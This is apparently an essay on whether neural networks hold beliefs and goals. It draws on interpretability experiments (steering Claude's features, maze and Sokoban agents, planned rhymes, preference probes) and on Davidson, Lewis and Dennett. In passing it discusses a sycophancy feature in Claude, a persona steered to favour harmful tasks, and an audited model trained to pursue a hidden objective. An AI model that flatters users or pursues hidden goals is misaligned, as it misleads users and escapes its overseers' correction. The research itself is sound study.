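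The feature may represent the concept of the bridge, so that amplifying it makes related words more likely. It may produce a habit of mentioning the bridge. It could also be a goal of steering conversations towards the bridge, or a false belief that Claude is the bridge. Any of the four would make Claude talk about the bridge a great deal, so we can't tell from the experiment which is right.

Another feature responded to bugs in computer code. When the researchers amplified it, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they made it strongly negative, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced. With a small change to the prompt, Claude instead rewrote the code without the bug. The first two results suggest that the researchers had changed something more like a belief about whether the code had a bug, although someone who saw only the rewriting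 might think they had given Claude the goal of fixing code.

Chalmers raises the same problem for a feature that is active when Claude flatters people. He points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature might reflect a trait rather than an explicit goal of being sycophantic. He finds that the results don't settle which it is. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn against inferring much from a feature's existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

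### A two-by-two test

To separate these readings, researchers can independently change the candidate goal vector and the model's belief about which action leads to which outcome. This test relies on the principle that agents do what they believe will bring about what they want. Chalmers thinks this principle is probably part of what it is to believe and desire, so he expects AI systems to follow some version of it. If the vector is a goal, changing the belief should change the model's action but not the outcome it seeks. If the vector is a habit, the model should keep taking the same action even when it no longer leads to that outcome.

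Suppose a user asks Claude for its opinion of a mediocre poem. In half of the trials, the prompt shows that she enjoys praise. In the other half, it shows that praise annoys her and blunt criticism delights her. The researchers amplify the sycophancy feature in half of each group. If Claude normally praises the poem 40% of the time for either user, the three readings might predict these rates of praise:

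| What the feature is | Amplified, user likes praise | Amplified, user likes criticism | Not amplified, either user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of sycophancy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Habit of praising | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Goal of pleasing the user | 90% | 10% | 40% |

The measure to look at is how far the feature's effect depends on the belief. For the goal, it is (90 − 40) − (10 − 40), or 80 percentage points. For the habit, it is (90 − 40) − (90 − 40), which is zero. An experiment that used only the user who likes praise would get the same result for both. (If the feature carried the concept, amplifying it might make Claude talk about flattery without giving any more of it.)

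If the researchers change the belief by writing "she likes criticism" in the prompt, the word "criticism" may itself lead Claude to criticise. It would be better to describe how warmly she thanked the last person who gave her work a harsh review, so that Claude has to work out what will please her.

A vector can also pass the test without being a goal. Claude might already aim to give users what they want, and the feature might encode the belief that this user wants to be pleased. Amplifying that belief would produce the same 80 points. To check, researchers could stop steering and give Claude evidence that the user doesn't care about being pleased. If the feature becomes less active, it is behaving like a belief. That result wouldn't be decisive, because a goal Claude adopted only as a means to another goal should also weaken once it stops being useful.

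### Cheese in a maze

This last difficulty affects one of the earliest attempts to find a goal inside a network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

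About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. The researchers found 11 that were active where the cheese was, and replaced them with the same channels from another maze. They then checked the network's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed that move in 40% of cases when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 activations, the network often went to the matching square and ignored the real cheese.

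The edited activation represents a place rather than a move, and the moves that lead there differ from maze to maze, so a simple habit such as always turning right can't explain the result. This covers part of the two-by-two test, but the researchers varied where moves led by using different mazes, not by changing the network's beliefs about a single maze.

The channels do badly on the fourth operation, however. If someone moves the cheese, the activity moves with it, as a belief about the cheese's location should. An agent that always wants cheese would also walk to the wrong square if it had a false belief about where the cheese was. Another experiment supports interpreting the channels as a belief. The researchers subtracted a vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and the network often behaved as if it saw no cheese. Adding the vector did not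 make the network more likely to go for the cheese, although one might expect it to if the vector were a desire.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. This can be true even if the channels are also beliefs, just as one register of the thermostat held both a belief about the dial and a goal for the room. An active square would represent both that the cheese is there and that the agent should go there. But the experiments did not find a separate state of wanting cheese that researchers could change without changing the cheese's apparent position.

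The top-right corner may be a better place to look for a goal, since it contained nothing for the network to see. The researchers built a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an altered version whose open squares reached higher. Adding the vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely.

There is also some evidence that the cheese works partly as a cue. Its straight-line distance helped to predict whether the network would go to it, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. If an agent were weighing how long the trip would be, only the number of steps should matter.

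### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the rules.

They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The labels came from what the agent later did. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked.

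To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
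|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit changed the means and the agent still reached the same outcome, as we would expect if it had a goal. But the edited vectors represent the plan, so the result shows that the agent can pursue the outcome by another route. It doesn't show what in the network makes the agent pursue that outcome.

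Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 "path channels", most of which stand for a box or the agent moving in a particular direction from each square. When they erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

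The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them towards each other, one square at a time. An obstacle puts a negative value at the end of a path. The weights that extend paths then carry this value back along the path, which weakens the path so that an alternative can take over. This is the third operation in the role of a goal, and researchers can follow it through the weights in this network.

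Eight other channels mostly mark where the targets are. Like the cheese channels, they track what is on the board, so they look like beliefs. The network moves boxes to the targets because a set of weights starts paths there, so the aim of getting boxes onto targets may not be an activation vector. One could call it a dispositional goal, following Chalmers's proposal that weights hold dormant attitudes. Or one could say that the network reliably brings about an outcome that it doesn't represent as something to bring about. The data-type account seems to favour the second description unless someone finds a state with that content that the network's operations read.

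Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the path channels resemble a value function, which scores possible actions, and that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The network does search for solutions, but its preference for short routes is a side effect of how it searches, which an observer could easily mistake for a goal. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, yet the path channels contain no penalty for length. The agent favors short routes because they usually connect first, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes.

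### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model can also aim at something several steps away. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Its second line ended "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit".

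They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The wording that led to it depended on the poem. After a line about moonlight, the model mentioned a meadow to get to "green". After one about rain, it wrote that the world was wet and green, and after one about books, it described vibrant shelves. The model thus reached the same outcome by means that changed with the context, which is close to what the two-by-two test requires of a goal.

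However, "green" doesn't rhyme with "light" or "fall". If the planned word served as a means to a rhyme, the model should have switched from "green" to a word that rhymed. The intervention may have been too strong to allow this, but the result leaves the link between the planned word and the wider aim of rhyming unclear. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

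Later findings on how common such planning is are mixed. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a state as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, for example by writing "an" because they are about to write "accountant". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In *Where’s the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *What's the plan?*, however, reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. These findings are compatible, since a model may respond to a vector that researchers add even if it makes little use of that information without the intervention.

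A planned word might also be a forecast rather than a goal. A language model learns by predicting text, so the "rabbit" features might predict that the line will end in "rabbit", a prediction that comes true because the model writes the line. Researchers could test this by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the features are a forecast, they should change to an ending that is now more likely, whereas a goal should persist and lead the model to find another way to "rabbit".

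### Preferences read from choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something more general than a planned word. They assembled 6,000 tasks, repeatedly asked a model to choose between two of them, and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of a task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

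The scores changed when the model's preferences did. When the prompt said "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese scored higher. The researchers also compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. With Gemma in its usual role as an assistant, the harmful ones scored 4.52 points lower on average. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text did not show this reversal, which suggests that the wording of the conversations doesn't explain the reversal in Gemma.

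The researchers then added the preference vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from the activations on the words of the other. As they varied the strength, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. But the methods they tried had no similar effect in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

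This vector affects how strongly the model favours a task, while the words of the task supply the content. The "rabbit" features, by contrast, specify an outcome themselves. This makes the vector much closer to a marker of attitude type, and it works for different characters. With six other personas, steering moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering also seemed to make the evil character more evil, but it did not make the assistant measurably more evil.

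The same vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. A researcher who had started with true and false sentences might well have called it a truth direction. Since the statements were things for the model to say, the probe may have detected an assistant's preference for saying what is true. Alternatively, the network may use one direction both to accept claims and to favour tasks. Gilg and colleagues cite an earlier study of another model, which found an axis that controlled judgements of both value and truth. If the network does use one direction for both, researchers could not tell from the direction alone whether they had found a belief or a goal, and would have to look at which operations use it in each case.

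Researchers using probes can also mistake someone else's preferences for the model's, or overestimate how accurately a probe detects preferences. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to predict from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2% for another small classifier. With three extra controls, accuracy was only about 60%. Even perfect accuracy would have shown that the model had information about what people like, which is closer to a belief than to a goal.

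Gilg and colleagues showed each pair of tasks in both orders, so their steering result isn't a habit of picking whichever task comes first. But choosing a task always led to doing that task. To complete the two-by-two test, researchers could tell Gemma that the labels are crossed, so that answering "A" starts task B. If steering towards task A gives the model the goal of doing that task, the model should answer "B". If the vector only draws the model to the words the vector is attached to, the model should still answer "A".

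It would help to try the test first on a model whose goal researchers already know, such as the one Samuel Marks and colleagues audited in 2025, which was trained to pursue a hidden objective. If the test failed to find a goal in that model, researchers would have reason to doubt its results on other models.

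## Realist and interpretationist readings of the same network

Most states that researchers have found in networks play only part of the role of a belief or a goal. The edited GPT-J, for example, used the Eiffel Tower's new location in travel advice but not when a sentence began with Rome. Philosophers would disagree about whether this model believes the tower is in Rome, and more experiments might not settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about what a belief is.

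Realists hold that a system has beliefs and goals because of how it works inside, whether or not anyone would find it useful to describe it that way. Interpretationists hold that it has them because describing it that way makes sense of it. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all wrote about such attitudes in terms of interpretation, but disagreed about which facts an interpretation has to fit.

### Davidson on behaviour and charity

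In the 1970s Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker while knowing nothing about his language or his beliefs. Suppose a stranger says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby. An interpreter could work out what the words mean from what he believes, or what he believes from what the words mean, but she starts with neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was that she should assume the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, then look for the beliefs and meanings that best fit everything he says and does.

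Davidson, as quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, thought that what a "fully informed interpreter" could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. On this view, beliefs depend on an ideal interpreter, and actual interpreters can get them wrong. But Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour as evidence.

This restriction matters for the cleaning robot that turns left when its battery is low. One version stores a map and a reward function, and another has only a two-line table. If the two behave alike in every situation, Davidson's interpreter has to attribute the same beliefs and goals to both, because she can't look inside them or edit the map.

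The edited GPT-J is a hard case for Davidson's principle of charity because no interpretation makes it both right and consistent. An interpreter could say that it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but fails to recall this when someone mentions Rome first, or that it has no settled belief about the tower. If both interpretations make equally good sense of all of the model's output, then on Davidson's view neither is the single correct one.

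### Lewis on all the physical facts

Lewis let the interpreter of Karl use every physical fact about him, including the facts about his brain. In 1972 he had also proposed a way to get from such facts to attitudes, which *AI Wellbeing* outlines. One collects the platitudes of everyday psychology, replaces the words for mental states with variables, and looks for states that make the result true. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. A very short one might be:

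*There are states X and Y such that evidence changes X, and X and Y together cause actions that would make Y's content true if X's content were true.*

Whatever fills the place of X is a belief, and whatever fills the place of Y is a goal. Lewis's sentence doesn't mention an interpreter, so he needs neither an actual nor an ideal one. The sentence also looks a lot like the specification of an abstract data type, which requires that there is some way to store the data so that certain operations obey certain laws. The title of Mitchell and Plotkin's paper, "Abstract Types Have Existential Type", refers to the same "there is" form.

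Lewis can treat the two robots differently even though they behave alike, because the robot with a map has separate states that fit X and Y and the robot with a table doesn't. He required a state to fit only most of the platitudes, so the edited state in GPT-J might be close enough to count as a belief, though "most" is not an exact threshold. Lewis could also ask whether the edit left a second copy of the fact unchanged, in which case the model has two conflicting beliefs.

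### Dennett on patterns that predict

To take Dennett's intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Dennett as saying that if this predicts the system's behaviour well, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Dennett later described attitudes as real patterns. A pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item, even if the description gets some items wrong. Such a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, so attitudes don't depend on an actual interpreter. The predictor doesn't have to be ideal either, since the intentional stance is most useful to someone who can't calculate what every part of the system will do.

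One can treat almost anything as an agent, so Dennett requires that doing so explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat may well fail this condition, since "the heater runs when B is greater than A" is already as simple as any account of what the thermostat believes and wants.

The description "it believes the tower is in Rome" fits a pattern in GPT-J's behaviour, with some errors. It predicts the model's travel advice but not what the model does with sentences that begin with Rome. Dennett accepts that the same behaviour can contain two patterns with errors in different places, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the system's real beliefs. Someone planning trips with the model and someone checking its geography might reasonably prefer different patterns.

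### The intentional stance in interpretability research

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopt Dennett's view for practical reasons. They say a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. Programmers already do this. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini thinks he is using one Python tool when he is using another, add a correction to the prompt, and get the result he wanted.

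Someone who takes the intentional stance can still question what behaviour appears to show. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe falsely that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The crossed-labels test for Gemma's preference vector uses the same reasoning.

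The method works better on animals than on language models because people can usually guess what an animal wants. Smith and colleagues cite the "four Fs" of feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. An observer who knows the goal can infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, the observer often knows neither the beliefs nor the goals, like someone watching the ice-cream seller's bets.

In a footnote comparing their view with representationalism, Smith and colleagues suggest that an explicit internal representation of something may be sufficient for believing it, but isn't necessary. A successful probe could then support a claim about belief, but a failed probe couldn't refute it. The claim of sufficiency fits awkwardly with their own definition, since a representation that never affected behaviour wouldn't help anyone predict it. They would presumably have to add that the system uses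 the representation.

They also allow that there may be no fact about which of several attributions is correct. A man arrives at his office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and perhaps nothing about him determines which of these he believes. But these are all candidate beliefs, and none is a desire for the card to be at home, so the example gives no reason to think that attitude types are indeterminate.

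### Discovered attacks in chess

A chess player makes a discovered attack by moving one piece so that a piece behind it attacks something. Smith and colleagues consider a program that picks moves by searching possible moves and replies. It may make discovered attacks so often that an opponent learns to prepare for them. Yet the program need not contain any feature for discovered attacks, because each one can come from a separate search in which that move happened to score highest.

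This is an objection to looking for attitude types in vectors. A researcher could search every activation for the goal of making discovered attacks and not find it, even though attributing that goal to the program would help her beat it. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models. They use it to show that regular behaviour needn't have a single internal cause, and they suggest that models which reason in activations instead of text might work somewhat like a search.

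A realist can accept the example and deny that the program has this goal. The program has a record of the board that it updates after every move, and a way of scoring positions that it uses to choose moves. These states have recognisable roles in how it plays, whereas a discovered attack is just a means that it finds afresh each time.

The Sokoban network shows why the distinction can matter. An observer could predict most of its routes by supposing that it wants short ones, but not the longer routes that researchers got it to take. An interpretationist might reply that a better interpretation would have covered these exceptions too. That is fair, but the researchers found the exceptions by studying the network's mechanism. If the best interpretation has to fit whatever such study reveals, the interpretationist's view becomes much less like Davidson's and more like Lewis's.

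Smith and colleagues also imagine a model that consists of an enormous table of stored responses to every possible input, borrowing the case from the philosopher Ned Block. Nothing inside it would distinguish its lies from its honest answers. An interpreter limited to behaviour would have to attribute to it the same beliefs as a system that reasons, which many people find absurd. The usual reply is that nobody could build the table, and Smith and colleagues note that storing GPT-3's output for every input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. However, the robot with a two-line table poses the same problem and would be easy to build.

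### What dispositions leave out

Representationalists often argue against dispositionalism, a close relative of interpretationism. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways, and on some versions to think and feel in certain ways too. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version on which someone with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case of a believer. One of his examples is a driver who reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, sets off towards it, and remembers the email only as he gets near. Schwitzgebel holds that the driver partly believes the bridge is closed, and that once we know what he would do and feel in every situation, there is nothing more to find out about his belief.

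Representationalists think that there is. The driver may have stored the information and failed to retrieve it, or stored it in a form that only the sight of the road could bring back. People can also store conflicting beliefs separately. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Presumably he used different parts of this picture on different occasions. GPT-J would be similar if it had two copies of the fact about the tower. Researchers could test this by looking for the second copy in the network, and Schwitzgebel's view makes it hard to explain why such a test is possible.

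An old card-sorting experiment also supports representationalism. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and more accurate than people asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the piles are identical. Representationalists explain the difference by how people represent the task, since the second instruction contains two negations to process. A dispositionalist can add "sorts slowly" to the list of dispositions, but this restates the result without explaining it.

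There is also a causal argument for identifying beliefs with representations. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, a disposition to draw conclusions from a belief does nothing until some event triggers it, and the obvious candidate is a representation becoming active. A dispositionalist might reply that the representation causes the belief-like behaviour without being the belief. But if the representation explains everything the belief was supposed to explain, it is hard to see what the dispositionalist gains by refusing to call it a belief.

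Representationalists still have to say what makes a representation a belief and not a goal. Some appeal to psychological laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. For example, in 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a dull task had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie, so they changed their belief instead.

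If laws like this one define belief, a network that never rationalises in this way may have no beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* notes that critics call such definitions chauvinistic. Even a firmly realist account can include a convention, because someone has to decide which laws are essential to belief and which are quirks of human beings, and the facts about a network's internals don't determine the answer.

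### Robust representations and uncertain actions

The readings agree about some systems. *AI Wellbeing* describes the residents of Smallville, a simulated town, each of which combines a language model with a text file of its observations, plans and goals. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited all the others and asked them for ideas. An interpretationist can say that little would connect the day's conversations without this goal. A representationalist can point to English sentences in the file that have contents and affect what the resident does.

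The same file can hold both beliefs and desires, with desires in sentences that begin "You desire that". As with the word "target" in the thermostat's memory, these words mark a goal only because of how the system processes them. The language model processes such sentences differently from the others, and explaining why requires looking inside the model, where the realist and interpretationist readings differ again.

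In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply both traditions to language models. They draw five conditions from theories of representation: a system's internal states should carry information, affect what it does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection, such as training. Their evidence on structure includes the finding that GPT-3 could work out numerical codes for blues when given codes only for shades of red. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five conditions and have robust internal representations.

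Whether the models also have beliefs and desires remains open, because both traditions require dispositions to act. Coding agents provide the best evidence that they do, since these agents break a task into parts, write and test the code, and revise their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may leave competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

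They think the most serious problem is instability. If a slight rewording of a prompt changes what a model does, its outputs don't look like different means to one end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give inconsistent answers because it sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

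The same transcripts could fit both the first reply, which describes many sincere agents, and the second, which describes one insincere agent. Evidence from inside the network may help decide between them. Gilg and colleagues found that the same preference vector steered Gemma's choices while it played several characters, which suggests that some of the mechanism for choosing is shared between characters. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have the easier task because researchers have full access to a model's internals. But instability is a problem for representationalists too. If a state guides behaviour after one prompt and has no effect after another, it is doubtful that it plays the role of a belief.

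Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that bears on which parts of a model could hold beliefs. Helton holds that someone has a belief only if she ought to change it when she meets strong counterevidence, and that nobody ought to do what she can't do, so a state that can't change in response to such evidence isn't a belief. A model's weights don't change after training, whatever evidence a user presents. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do respond to evidence in the prompt, so a model could have occurrent beliefs even if it has no dispositional ones. On that view, the facts stored in its weights would guide action and inference without being beliefs, contrary to Chalmers's proposal that weights hold dispositional attitudes.

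### Networks with no separate beliefs

Eliminativists say that beliefs and desires don't exist, just as witches don't. Around 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that this would follow if human brains worked like certain neural networks. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items. A person can lose one and keep the rest, and she can act because of one belief even when another would have given her just as good a reason.

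Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 simple sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks' weights differed throughout, and the researchers couldn't identify any part of the second network as the additional belief. Since most of the weights contribute to every answer, it also seemed pointless to ask which stored fact had caused a particular answer.

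Later work weakens this argument without fully answering it. A variable can correspond to a direction across many units even when it matches no set of individual units, as in the network trained on the puzzle about pairs. Researchers have also changed single squares on the internal boards of Othello-playing networks. Comparing the weights of two networks isn't a good test, because they could store the same belief in different ways, by representation independence. But the edit to GPT-J was less tidy than common sense suggests it should be, so networks may have beliefs that are only partly separate.

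Chalmers has a reply that works even if a system's beliefs and desires aren't separate at all. He holds that a system can have attitudes without inner sentences and without an architecture built around belief and desire. If those categories are too crude, as Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued, researchers can design better ones. He proposes generalised attitudes for this purpose, which may include "models" and "probabilities" as well as goals, and whose contents may be more like maps than sentences. Lewis hoped to analyse every attitude in terms of belief and desire, but Chalmers leaves the list open. He grants that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its attitudes, but he thinks the algorithmic account would be hard for people to follow, would not explain why the system acted, and would miss generalisations that hold across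 different algorithms.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can support interpreting it as having that belief, whether or not it really believes anything. The two robots behave in the same way, so they have the same quasi-beliefs. Their generalised attitudes may differ, since these depend on what each robot computes. Designing new categories avoids the eliminativist's complaint about the old ones, but the designer must then choose whether behaviour alone determines which attitudes a system has.

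### Where the data-type account fits

The data-type account is realist about operations. Whether evidence rewrites a state, and whether the system searches for ways to make the state's content true, don't depend on anybody interpreting the system. This makes the account closest to Lewis's view. Like representationalism, it requires a state for the operations to read, but it doesn't require inner sentences or the laws of human psychology.

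When a state only partly fits a role, the account lists the operations that apply to it. The edited state in GPT-J, for example, passes some tests of use and fails another. A yes-or-no answer about whether it fits the role requires a rule for how many laws the state must satisfy. Nothing in the network determines that rule, but the list of operations is the same whichever rule someone chooses.

Whether a state counts as a belief or a goal depends on which alignment maps the interpreter may use, so the account's realism is only as strong as the case for limiting those maps. If acceptable maps assign a state different types, its type depends on a convention, just as George's beliefs depend on Curry's everyday models.

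### Which arguments show indeterminacy

Willard Van Orman Quine argued in 1960 that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* extends this worry to AI systems, where it could matter in practice because whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. But a tie between interpretations might only mean that the interpreter can't tell which is right, unless we assume that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation assigns.

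Whether interpretations tie also depends on which facts count. The two betting machines make the same bets, but one stores probabilities and utilities separately and the other stores only their products. On Davidson's view, the split between belief and goal is indeterminate for both machines. On Lewis's view, it is determinate for the first and indeterminate for the second, so someone who has seen only the first machine's bets faces underdetermination, which she can resolve by examining what the machine stores.

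The main arguments can be sorted in this way:

| Argument | Facts it takes into account | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The ice-cream seller's bets | All her choices | Underdetermination; indeterminacy only if choices are all that matters |
| Many planners and rewards for one policy | All possible behaviour | The same |
| The machine that stores products | All its workings | Indeterminacy about how belief and goal divide |
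| The keycard | What the man says and does | Indeterminacy of exact content, but not of type |
| Unlimited alignment maps | Every weight and activation | Indeterminacy of the algorithm, if all maps are legitimate |
| Discovered attacks | The program's workings | Neither; a useful attribution may match no single state |

GPT-J may instead be a borderline case, because "believes", like "bald", has no exact boundary. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike other minds that there is no determinate fact about how our present concepts apply to them. A more precise definition would remove this kind of indeterminacy, but researchers can still find out everything about what the state does without one.

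*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* suggests that interpretationists could try to avoid ties between interpretations by justifying stricter constraints, such as ideal rationality. Lewis's approach suggests adding facts about how a system works to the constraints, which would break many of the ties that behaviour leaves. This wouldn't break the tie for the machine that stores only products, but that machine has no hidden preference, and a researcher can predict every bet it will make from the products alone.
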